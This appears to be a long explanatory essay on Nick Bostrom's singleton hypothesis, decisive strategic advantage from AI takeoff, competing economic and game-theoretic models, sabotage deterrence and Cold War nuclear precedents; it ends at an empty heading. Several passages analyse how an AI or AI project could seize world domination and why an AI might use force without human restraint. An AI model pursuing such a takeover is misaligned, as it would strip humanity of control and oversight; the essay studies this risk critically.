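# Nick Bostrom on the singleton, decisive strategic advantage and the future of the state system

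## What a singleton is and why Bostrom expects one

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who writes about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and the long-term future of humanity. He directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University until it closed in April 2024, and his *Media resources and contact information* page now lists him as director of research at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. "Singleton" is his word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He thinks intelligent life from Earth will probably form one, and that AI is one possible cause.

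Humanity now lives in a state system rather than a singleton, with close to two hundred sovereign states and no authority above them that can compel them all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), this system became entrenched in Europe with the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. *World Government* credits the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes with the classic account of sovereignty as the supreme legal power to coerce the people of a particular territory. Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the lack of a common ruler over states, whether or not there is disorder.

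### The definition

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, took the term from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member. He writes that a singleton's powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton must have no rival within reach. A world government would therefore not qualify if independent space colonies existed nearby, but many singletons could share one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

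A world government is only one way to meet this definition. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine (in his usage, one that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains) powerful enough that nobody could thwart its plans. A singleton doesn't need a ruler, in his view. If every advanced culture came to hold the same basic values, those values and the people who held them would together make up an "agency" in his broad sense. A moral code could also form a singleton if it required its followers to favor one another. Once enough people had adopted it and could check who complied, outsiders would do better by joining, and the code might spread until everyone followed it.

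These arrangements can all solve global coordination problems, in which all parties would gain from restraint but none can rely on the others to show it. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, describes the idea as humanity behaving roughly like a coherent agent. That condition is demanding, but it allows a lot of variety within a singleton. Bostrom compares the inside of a singleton to a liberal democracy, where people pursue many conflicting goals. A machine singleton might only guarantee security, and its inhabitants might hardly notice it from day to day.

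A singleton need not abolish states. In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, the political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003) gives the fullest account of how they might survive. His "world state" is an organization with a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence. Countries could keep their own politics, economies and cultures, and even their armies, which would enforce common decisions under contract. But they would lose the right to decide when to use force, and would become "local realizations of a larger state". In a later talk, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, Wendt (2015) also left education and taxation to individual countries, and compared them to the fifty American states, which have their own police forces and national guards.

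Wendt's minimal version is a borderline case because Bostrom lists taxation among the things a singleton can control. Whether it qualifies depends largely on whether the top authority could step in if it chose to. Either way, France or Japan might still exist after the state system had ended, with a parliament and a flag, but it would no longer be the highest authority.

### Three routes

One state might come to dominate the rest, by conquest or by a lead so large that resistance is pointless. Its institutions would then become the singleton, and every other state would be a subject or a dependency. Wendt allows for this route but doubts that the result would be stable. He argues that if the Axis powers had conquered the world in the Second World War, they would have had to grant the conquered peoples full standing or face revolts that broke up the empire.

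A company, or an AI system it had built, might gain supremacy instead, and then even the company's home government would lose its supremacy. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a way for companies to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do about the full range of human intellectual work. One or more corporations would build it, with shareholders from many countries, within a framework that governments define. This would keep companies subordinate to states, so a corporate singleton would be possible only if such a framework were missing or failed.

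States might also unite by agreement. After the atomic bombings of Japan, Albert Einstein called for a world government with sole control of offensive weapons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such plans failed because of Cold War distrust, with the Soviet Union treating Western proposals as attempts to impose American capitalism. More recently, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes something narrower, a joint project with a monopoly on developing AGI. The project would be modeled on the satellite organization Intelsat and designed to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. The holder of such a monopoly would not yet be a singleton but might have the means to become one.

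Bostrom's shared values and self-enforcing code fit none of these routes neatly, because nobody conquers anyone and nobody signs a treaty.

### The singleton hypothesis and its supports

The singleton hypothesis is the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls it an open question but thinks it is "more likely true than not". He gives no date or exact probability.

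In the hypothesis, "eventually" could mean in fifty years or in fifty thousand. "Earth-originating intelligent life" covers machines as well as people, so the hypothesis would hold even if AI systems formed a singleton long after humans had died out. The state system could also end without a singleton, for instance if a few rival AI-run powers replaced it. Evidence for the hypothesis is therefore not necessarily evidence that today's states will soon be displaced.

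Bostrom gives four reasons to expect a singleton. One is a historical trend toward larger political units, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to today's alliances and international bodies. He takes this trend partly from Robert Wright's book *Nonzero* and says that extrapolating it leads to a singleton.

Technology is another reason Bostrom expects a singleton. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, faster communication and AI would all make it easier for one authority to govern everyone and detect challengers. Bostrom notes that other technologies would have the opposite effect. Cryptography, for example, could hinder a singleton that relies on strong central control. The technologies that favor a singleton mostly make it more feasible by removing an old obstacle to ruling the world from one center, but they don't give anyone a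 new reason to try.

He also says that one agency might gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and use it to stop others from catching up. Of the four, this one depends least on broad consent and could be the fastest.

Bostrom's last reason for expecting a singleton is growing demand for coordination. If some problems need a singleton to solve them, and people come to feel those problems more keenly, support for one could grow gradually. A catastrophe could speed this up. Bostrom's precedents are the League of Nations and the United Nations, both of which grew out of world wars. These precedents are weaker than they look. The two wars killed about ten million and more than fifty million people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and led to demand for a world government, but the bodies that followed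 left their members sovereign. Bostrom adds that if a singleton's drawbacks outweigh its benefits, "enlightened resistance" may lower the chance of one forming.

### How far the trend can carry the argument

The number of political units has fallen over the long run from hundreds of thousands to about two hundred. The early figures are rough estimates, but no plausible error in them would overturn the decline. Carneiro, in *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, a 2005 lecture, estimated that about half a million autonomous units existed around 1500 BC, most of them single villages, against 193 when he spoke. Wendt cites Carneiro's earlier estimate of 600,000 in 1000 BC, but in his 2015 talk dated that number to 5,000 years ago.

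Robert Carneiro also explains why it happened, and his explanation makes the trend harder to extrapolate. In the Amazon, where land was plentiful, villages that lost a war could move away. In the river valleys of coastal Peru, there was desert on both sides, so the losers stayed and submitted. Conquest turned villages into chiefdoms, and stronger chiefdoms then conquered weaker ones until some valleys had kingdoms. Carneiro expects the trend to end in world unification, after hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. In his lecture he leaves open whether force or consent would complete it, but in an interview published with the lecture he says that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily.

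Conquest is much harder among states with nuclear weapons. The old trend can therefore end in a singleton only if someone finds a new way to win, such as the technological lead Bostrom describes, or if states unite voluntarily, which has little precedent on this scale. The trend thus depends on Bostrom's other reasons for expecting a singleton and is not really a separate one.

Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, made the extrapolation explicit. They used an "effective number" of states, a measure that political scientists usually apply to parties. It is calculated by squaring each state's share of the world's area or population, adding the squares and dividing one by the sum, so large states count for more than microstates. If one of ten states held 90 percent of the land and the other nine split the rest evenly, the effective number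 would be about 1.2. This number has fallen exponentially over 5,000 years. If the decline continued, it would reach a single state around the year 3700 measured by area and 5000 measured by population. Combining these dates with estimates from the size of the largest state gives about 4600.

They warn that "projections are not predictions", and that the number and size of states have often changed greatly within a hundred years. Even if the dates they project are right, they are so far in the future that the trend gives almost no reason to expect a singleton in this century or the next.

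Since 1945, however, the number of states has grown. The United Nations' *UN Member States on the Record* lists 51 founding members in 1945 and 193 members now. Some of that increase came from existing states joining late, as Switzerland did in 2002, but most came from new states. The United Nations' list of admissions shows seventeen countries entering in 1960, sixteen of them African, and a second wave in the early 1990s after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. Few states merged, though Tanganyika and Zanzibar did in 1964, and the two Yemens and the two Germanys did in 1990. Egypt and Syria united in 1958 but were separate again by 1961.

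In E-International Relations' *What's Happening to the Number and Size of Nations?*, the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore write that the number of independent states has nearly tripled since the Second World War. They explain the increase as the result of a trade-off. A large state offers a strong defense and a big domestic market, but people in a small one can agree more easily on taxes and public services. Free trade and military alliances reduce the advantages of size. Catalonia, for example, has less need to stay in Spain if the European Union gives it a large market. Democracy also makes it harder to hold unwilling regions by force.

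This gives Bostrom a partial answer. His trend concerns levels of organization, and new levels have appeared above the state in the same decades that the number of states grew. Small countries can be independent partly because of those higher levels. But none of the organizations above the state has the powers in his definition. Indonesia withdrew from the United Nations in 1965 and returned by choice the next year, and Britain left the European Union. A singleton could prevent such an exit if the exit threatened its supremacy. The growth of increasingly loose organizations with more and more members is not evidence that anyone is acquiring that power.

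### Wendt's different argument for a similar end

Wendt's argument for a world state does not rely on one party making a technological breakthrough. It starts from anarchy, in which states have no protector and must arm themselves. Better weapons can win wars, so rivals copy every advance, and war grows more destructive over time. Drawing on the political theorist Daniel Deudney, Wendt argues that nuclear missiles have made states almost as easy to kill as individuals are in Hobbes's state of nature, and Hobbes thought this vulnerability justified a common ruler.

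Wendt admits that this is not enough. Nuclear deterrence holds off war, so states may prefer a tense standoff to giving up sovereignty. Even if all states would gain by giving it up together, each has reason to fear going first. He therefore adds the desire for recognition, a motive he takes from the German philosopher Hegel. People and groups want others to accept them as having standing and rights, and will fight for it. Political orders that deny recognition stay unstable because the people denied it keep struggling, and because those in power place little value on respect from people who have no choice.

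Wendt argues that under these pressures, states move from treating each other as enemies to accepting each other's sovereignty while still fighting limited wars. They then renounce war, and later promise to defend one another. Under each of these arrangements a state can still change its mind and attack, so none is final until a common authority takes over enforcement. In 2003 he guessed that this would take 100 to 200 years, with a question mark after the second number. He repeated the guess in 2015 but said his argument didn't depend on it.

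The weak point in Wendt's argument is the great powers, which he calls arguably the greatest hurdle. He expects them to drop their resistance as destructive weapons spread and smaller states become able to threaten them, but they might just as well respond by tightening control over those weapons. He also counts the post-1945 rise in the number of states in his favor, because colonized peoples were winning the recognition that a stable union would need. That is a coherent reading of decolonization, but it is a little too convenient, because he also cites the earlier fall in the number of states as evidence. If both a fall and a rise confirm the theory, it cannot be tested by counting states.

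In his reply, *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005), Vaughn Shannon objects that calling a world state inevitable distracts from human choice and from the conditions that might make one possible. Deudney doesn't share Wendt's view either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now regards a top-down world state as impractical and favors a federal order of mutual restraints.

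Wendt and Bostrom also disagree about which singletons could last. Wendt thinks a world empire that denied its subjects equal recognition would sooner or later break apart. Bostrom thinks a singleton, good or bad, might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. Wendt's evidence comes from rulers who had no such tools. If the tools work, the struggle for recognition may continue only in people's minds, or end altogether, without ever threatening the regime.

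### What a singleton could gain and lose

Whether a singleton will form is one question and whether it would be good is another. Bostrom says singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and his case for a good one rests on problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve:

- A singleton could prevent arms races, which are expensive even when no war follows and could end in extinction if the weapons are powerful enough.
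- It could prevent a race to colonize space. The economist Robin Hanson has a model in which competing colonizers burn up the resources of the cosmos, and Bostrom cites it as a prediction of what happens without a singleton.
- It could prevent extreme inequality, such as a single state or small group using superintelligence to seize enormous resources. The winner of such a contest might itself form a singleton, so this benefit belongs to one that people set up beforehand on fairer terms.
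- It could control harmful evolutionary pressures. Competition rewards whatever survives and multiplies, which need not be anything worth having, and a singleton could change what gets rewarded.

A singleton also carries the risk of turning out bad. States can go bad too, but a bad singleton would take a whole civilization with it, a risk Bostrom compares to putting all one's eggs in one basket. A state that ruins its economy today may fall behind its competitors, lose people to emigration, face intervention, or adopt better technology from abroad. Its citizens can also see from other countries that life could be different. A bad singleton would have no outside competitors, and its people would have nowhere else to go. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might reduce this risk by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it, though this would help only if the authority at the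 top wanted it to.

He also expects bureaucracy to be a serious burden for some singletons. Immanuel Kant had a related worry in the eighteenth century. He thought that laws lose their force as a government's range increases, and that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" before collapsing into anarchy. Bostrom answers that a singleton need not have the vices of large human bureaucracies, particularly if it runs on very different technology. That seems fair, but he claims only that such a singleton is possible and doesn't say how likely it is.

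Creating a singleton could be dangerous, especially if one nation tried to impose it by force while others could still fight back. Bostrom points out that trying to prevent one could be dangerous too. The stability that would let a good singleton keep the peace indefinitely would also protect a bad one, so people might never get to correct a mistake they made in setting it up.

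## Whether a lead in AI could become decisive: the reasoning and the models

Chapter 5 of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains his fullest case that AI could produce a singleton. He asks whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. A project with that advantage could form a singleton, though it might choose not to.

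### The speed of the takeoff

Bostrom's answer depends mainly on how long the takeoff lasts, meaning the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If it takes hours, days or weeks, two projects are unlikely to go through it at the same time, so the first will almost certainly finish before another starts. If it takes many years or decades, several projects can go through it at the same time without any of them getting far enough ahead to overpower the rest. If the takeoff is of medium length, either outcome is possible.

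Copying narrows the gap between projects because it is easier than inventing. Followers can read the leader's papers, hire its staff, take apart its products or steal its files, and they can avoid its dead ends. But Bostrom thinks a project that is far enough ahead may easily stay there. A team far behind may lack the hardware or know-how to use what it copies, and a leader with much better AI has less need to publish or sell anything. Katja Grace (2014) summarized the chapter for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7*. One participant asked why a government with access to the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another answered that the code might be designed for different hardware, and that the follower might be slow to accept that its own approach had lost.

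Bostrom gives the example of a medium takeoff that lasts twelve months, with the leader starting six months before its nearest rival. A project reaches what he calls the crossover point after nine months, and from then on the AI improves mainly through its own work.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff begins | Month 0 | Month 6 |
| Crossover point | Month 9 | Month 15 |
| Superintelligence | Month 12 | Month 18 |

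When the leader finishes, its rival is still three months short of crossover.

Bostrom gives only this one case, but simple arithmetic extends it. The leader finishes before the follower's crossover if its lead is longer than the final stretch of the takeoff, from crossover to completion, which here is 12 − 9 = 3 months. The length of this stretch therefore matters more than the total length of the takeoff. A ten-year takeoff with a three-month final stretch would give the same result from the same lead, so a leader could win decisively without a fast takeoff. A one-year takeoff with crossover at month two would require a lead of more than ten months.

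The example assumes that both projects advance at the same rate, that the follower learns nothing from the leader, and that nobody interferes. It also assumes that progress is fastest at the end. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's summary of the previous chapter, Bostrom probably meant his growth curve as an example rather than a prediction.

Above all, the example assumes that finishing first means winning. The leader would have six months to disable the other projects and overcome governments that have armies and nuclear weapons before its rival had a superintelligence too. A timetable can't show that it would succeed. Grace adds that an AI could outperform all of humanity and still give nobody a decisive advantage, because its copies might work for many different owners. The leader would also have to want to dominate the world, and the United States did not try to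 do so when it alone had atomic bombs. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage, partly because people tend to avoid large risks.

### Growth spread over many rivals

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote a dissent for Grace's reading group. He argued that new technologies normally spread through the whole world, or at least through a wartime coalition. An inventor usually earns more by selling a technology than by hoarding it, and a small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than everyone else combined. He estimated that a project with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. In the comments he added that a thousandfold gain would leave such a project smaller than the world's militaries. The required gain falls as budgets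 rise, however, and a project that spent $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold gain to reach the same output.

Another participant, Diego Caleiro, objected that a conqueror could concentrate on defeating armies, or steal what others produce, instead of outproducing everyone. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that governments were more likely to seize a rich firm's assets than the other way round. He accepted Bostrom's point that a very fast jump in capability could be decisive, especially if it took the world by surprise, but without such a jump he saw little reason to treat AI as an exception.

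Christiano expected a future like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted that picture and argued that one project might still dominate. He wrote that several times in the past 300 years, a great power with a thirty-year technological lead could have conquered the world. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At the speed Christiano expected, a thirty-year lead would shrink to between about four months and three years, and leads of that size are common among technology projects.

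Daniel Kokotajlo also explained how a project could stay ahead without inventing more than everyone else combined. Each project in his model can use all public ideas plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets has the most ideas to work with. He thought a project could keep its secrets for long enough, since the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb. A project also wouldn't have to sell its inventions to survive, since DeepMind had run for years on its parent company's money. He estimated at least a 30 percent chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage in such a future.

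"My original argument was wrong," Kokotajlo later wrote in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 90 ideas its rival lacks, and the rival gains 30 ideas a year, the rival is three years behind. If public research then speeds everyone up tenfold, the rival gains 300 ideas a year, and the same 90 ideas put it less than four months behind. The lead is still worth three years of progress at the old pace, not the thirty it would be worth if the rival were still three years behind. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two cars accelerating onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. If each car relies on its own engine, the gap stays at three seconds. If a strong wind does most of the pushing, the gap in seconds shrinks, even though the distance between the cars grows slightly.

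His correction also weakens Bostrom's example. The lead stays at six months only if each project depends on its own work to improve. That is plausible after crossover, when most of the improvement comes from the AI itself. Before crossover, as Grace pointed out, most of it comes from the rest of the world, and the rival benefits from much of that too. The lead could therefore shrink during the first nine months. If it fell to three months or less, the follower would reach crossover before the leader had finished.

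Kokotajlo did not give up the conclusion entirely. He thought a company that did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead. A company might also capture its own government, through lobbying or worse means, and then would not have to fight it. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead and win a war easily, but he doubted that smaller entities such as companies could. On Christiano's view, a singleton that grew out of a slow takeoff would more likely be an existing great power than a startup.

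### When a lead feeds on itself

Christiano and Kokotajlo argued mostly from analogy and very simple models. Tobias Sytsma built a fuller model at RAND to find out when a lead grows and when it fades (*Decisive Economic Advantage*, 2026). Sytsma uses "decisive economic advantage" to mean a lead that keeps reinforcing itself until the follower can do nothing to restore the balance in time to matter.

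The model has two blocs of countries, and it tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they deploy it, and in hardware. Better AI is easier to deploy. Deployment produces experience that improves the AI, and the income it brings in pays for more hardware. Imitation and saturated markets work in the opposite direction. In the simplest case, with plenty of hardware and quick investment, two equations describe what happens once the initial head start has worn off:

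- Yearly change in quality gap = *a* × quality gap + *b* × deployment gap
- Yearly change in deployment gap = *c* × quality gap + *d* × deployment gap

The gaps are on a logarithmic scale. Negative values of *a* and *d* mean that imitation and similar forces are closing the gaps, while *b* and *c* measure how strongly each gap widens the other. Even if *a* and *d* are both negative, the lead grows whenever *b* × *c* is greater than *a* × *d*. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, *a* and *d* are −0.2 and *b* and *c* are 0.9, so the lead grows because *b* × *c* is 0.81 and *a* × *d* is only 0.04. In another, *a* and *d* are −0.25, *b* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.1, so the lead fades because *b* × *c* is only 0.005 and *a* × *d* is 0.0625. A positive *a* means that better AI directly speeds up the creation of better AI. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion, and in his model it is enough by itself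 to make the lead grow.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3 to 24 months and parameter values drawn at random from wide ranges. The blocs converged in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years. Longer head starts made extreme gaps more common but barely changed how often the blocs converged.

These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges he chose. He let *a* vary from −0.30 to 0.50, which built an intelligence explosion into about five-eighths of the runs. Those runs account for 1,942 of the 2,024 that reached a hundredfold gap. Of the remaining 1,500 or so runs, 82 reached it, or about 5 percent. The model therefore supports Christiano more than its headline figures suggest, because extreme dominance is possible but rare in it when AI does not accelerate its own improvement.

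Sytsma also assumes that AGI can replace human labor perfectly and that people can deploy it reliably. In his model, imitation never gets stronger as the gap widens. If it did, he notes, the gap could level off, though perhaps at a very large size. He also says explicitly that economic dominance doesn't amount to coercive power. A country with a hundredth of its rival's income might still have nuclear missiles. Even with an intelligence explosion, the hundredfold gap took about ten years to appear on average, which would give the follower plenty of time to notice.

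### Whether rivals would let a lead mature

A follower can try to stop the leader instead of catching up. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that superintelligence could give one state a "strategic monopoly" that overrides nuclear deterrence, but they expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to achieving one. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

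Rivals could begin by spying and covertly tampering with the training of AI models, then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and finally to missile strikes on datacenters. Burying the datacenters would offer limited protection, because Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime. If they are right, no state could count on getting through Bostrom's twelve months undisturbed, and the state system might survive because every great power could wreck the others' projects.

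This deterrent works only if rivals can find the project and recognize what it is about to achieve. Bostrom's chapter gives some reason to doubt that they could. He thought that a small team might build a superintelligence largely from open research, that a project designed to be secret from the start would be hard to trace, and that governments might not understand what was happening. The most advanced AI systems currently require huge datacenters, which are hard to hide, but better algorithms could change that.

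Rivals would also have to act early. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower responds once the leader's income is five times its own. A strong package of restrictions on the leader's computing power and expansion prevented a hundredfold gap in about 93 percent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only about 12 percent of those with one. He didn't model anything as drastic as bombing a datacenter, but the result suggests that sabotage would work best early, when it is hardest to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. The saboteur would also risk retaliation from a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, clear rules about escalation and datacenters far from cities to reduce these dangers. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

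Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, treat the threat of attack as a reason not to race at all. They assume for the sake of argument that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. A race would then give rivals a strong motive to attack. Losing control of an AI that could defeat any army would also be catastrophic, and the rapid progress that made it decisive would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if the AI stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have overwhelming power over their own country, which could end its democracy. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a state could avoid these dangers by pulling ahead gradually, because rivals would notice and its advances would spread abroad.

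They conclude that the great powers face a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same, so even imperfect inspections could give it enough confidence to hold back.

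That conclusion depends heavily on how much a state would gain by racing alone. If the payoff were 9 instead of 2, the required chance would rise to one in two. Above 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, puts a very high value on winning in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and argues that a longer lead would also improve safety because tight races are the most dangerous. Katzke and Futerman answer that a comfortable American lead might provoke China to attack, because China would have no hope of winning the race.

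Hendrycks and colleagues agree that a national project to seize a monopoly would be dangerous, but they expect states to break treaties that aren't backed by the threat of force. Katzke and Futerman think fear of the race might be enough to enforce a treaty. But in one of their own examples, the United States sees a 10 percent risk of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. A state concerned only with its survival would build it, which makes their view hard to accept.

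### A singleton after a period of balance

Several powers, which could be states, companies or AI systems, might come through the takeoff without any of them gaining a decisive lead. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes one such future, in which many AIs of roughly equal strength coexist for a long time, and notes that most discussion of AI has assumed a singleton instead. Bostrom argues in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* that such a balance could still give way to a singleton.

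A second technological jump could be large enough to give one of the powers the decisive advantage that nobody gained the first time. The objections about copying and sabotage would apply again, and the powers would probably be more alert after living through one takeoff. But repeated jumps favor a singleton, because a balance of power has to survive every one of them, while a singleton might last once it had formed. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* contains a similar argument, that it is unlikely that different groups would hold a decisive advantage at different times and none would use it to entrench itself.

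One power might also outgrow the others. Large organizations are hard to run partly because the people in them have interests of their own. A workforce of copied AIs that all shared one goal would largely avoid this problem, so a state or company that relied on them could keep growing far past the size at which a human organization would become unmanageable.

The powers might instead unite by treaty to gain the benefits of coordination that Bostrom sees in a singleton, but each would have to trust the others to keep the agreement. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who concluded that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also expose military secrets. AI inspectors, which Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, could ease that problem by examining a site and reporting only whether it complied. The parties could also build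 a shared AI to enforce the treaty. If it could compel all of them, they would have created a singleton by consent. They would first have to agree how to divide the gains, and a power that expected to be stronger in ten years would have good reason to wait.

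## What past technology races and the current AI race show

Past technology races give some evidence of how long leads last and what leaders do with them. In Box 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop, and estimates the lag between the leader and its nearest follower.

| Technology | Leader | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
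| Fission bomb | United States | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 |
| Multiple-warhead missile | United States | 60 |

The gaps average about 26 months, but three were four months or less and the other three were three years or more.

The gaps also depend on which milestone is used. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion in August 1953, nine months after the first American fusion explosion, but did not test a true two-stage weapon until November 1955. It flew the first intercontinental missile in 1957, well over a year before an American one flew its full range. Bostrom's table lists the United States first for these missiles only because it was the first to declare them ready for use.

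The list does show that leads of several years can occur between determined rivals, even when the follower has good spies. Five of the six gaps are longer than the three-month final stretch in Bostrom's example of a takeoff. But six cases that he chose for their strategic importance can't show how common such leads are. The same two governments ran all the races, so the list is no guide to competition between companies, and none of the technologies could speed up its own development.

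None of these leads ended in world domination either. The longest was in missiles that carry several warheads, each with its own target. Chyba (2020) explains that such missiles are dangerous in silos because one or two attacking warheads could destroy many, which tempts an enemy to strike first. They are much less tempting targets on submarines that nobody can find. The value of a lead therefore depends on how the two sides deploy their weapons. By 1970 the Soviet Union had more than a thousand intercontinental missiles with which to retaliate.

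The fission gap lasted so long partly because the Soviet Union had to find uranium and build reactors, even though its spies could steal a design. Ord (2022) describes the American bomb effort as the largest industrial project ever undertaken. One participant in Grace's reading group thought AI would be different, because a country that wanted to leave a shared project and start its own might only need to steal some thumb drives. The software could be stolen that way, but the country would also need a great many chips to run it.

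### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage, or could have built one. He describes two ways it might have created a singleton. It could have enlarged its arsenal and then threatened or attacked any country that started a nuclear program. Or it could have traded its monopoly for a strong world authority without national vetoes.

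Both ideas had prominent supporters. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued several times between 1945 and 1948 that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. He expected the threat to work. He later denied having proposed such a threat, then admitted it in a 1959 BBC interview. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack without delay. According to his obituary in *Life* magazine, he said that if others proposed bombing the Soviets tomorrow, he would ask why not today. Writers usually date the remark to 1950, after the American atomic monopoly had ended.

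The American government tried the other approach in June 1946, when its representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would control every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onward, and no great power could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, whereas the Soviet Union wanted all countries to ban and destroy them first. Bostrom says Stalin refused because the Soviet Union and its allies would have lost any vote. The order of the steps was also a problem, because the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own program while its rival still had the bomb. The Baruch Plan is mixed evidence of restraint, because the United States offered to give up its lead, but only after everyone else had submitted to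 control.

The United States also may not have been able to do much with its monopoly. The historian David Alan Rosenberg (1983), in *The Origins of Overkill*, put the American stockpile at two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in July 1946, thirteen in July 1947 and fifty in July 1948. The bombs were kept in pieces, and 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. Only about thirty aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned attack on seventy Soviet cities with 133 bombs would kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and it thought the Soviet army could still advance into Western Europe.

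In Grace's reading group, Joshua Fox thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly replacing the bombs it used. Another participant answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Rosenberg's figures support the second view, at least until 1948. Since the United States probably couldn't have dominated the world in those years, its restraint is weak evidence about whether a leader would pass up the chance.

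The early 1950s are a better test. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had around a hundred. In *A "Wasting Asset"*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg (1988) found serious support among American officials and officers for acting before the Soviet Union caught up. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower nevertheless rejected preventive war. This is evidence of restraint, but it comes from one democratic government, and nobody knows what Stalin would have done with the same lead.

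### Why a leader might hold back

Bostrom gives several reasons why people with a decisive advantage might not use it. One is that people tend to value additional resources less the more they already have, so they don't like to gamble with what they have. Suppose a power controls a quarter of the world's resources and could try to seize the rest, but would lose everything if it failed. If it valued resources in direct proportion to their amount, it would take the gamble at any chance of success above 25 percent. If it valued them in proportion to the square root of their amount, a quarter of the world would be worth half as much as all of it, and it would take the gamble only if the chance of success were above 50 percent.

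Many people also accept moral limits on what they may do to win. They may not be sure that their advantage is decisive. A leader who helps to set up a world government also has to worry that insiders will throw him out and run it themselves. A takeover could also be very expensive and kill many people.

Bostrom thinks these considerations might not restrain an AI. It could have goals for which twice the resources are twice as good, and no objection to using force. It might judge its chances far more accurately than a human government could. If its copies all shared one goal, it would have no insiders to fear, and it might find a way to win with smaller losses than war would bring.

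But an AI could also lack these traits. Its developers might train it to be cautious or to respect moral limits, and if people still controlled it, their fears would affect what it did. Even a very capable AI would find it hard to remove uncertainty. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani point out that nobody can test a nuclear first strike on the real target. They think relying on a first strike that was 95 percent effective would be a huge gamble. Such a strike could leave an enemy with 50 of its 1,000 warheads.

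### The Spanish conquests

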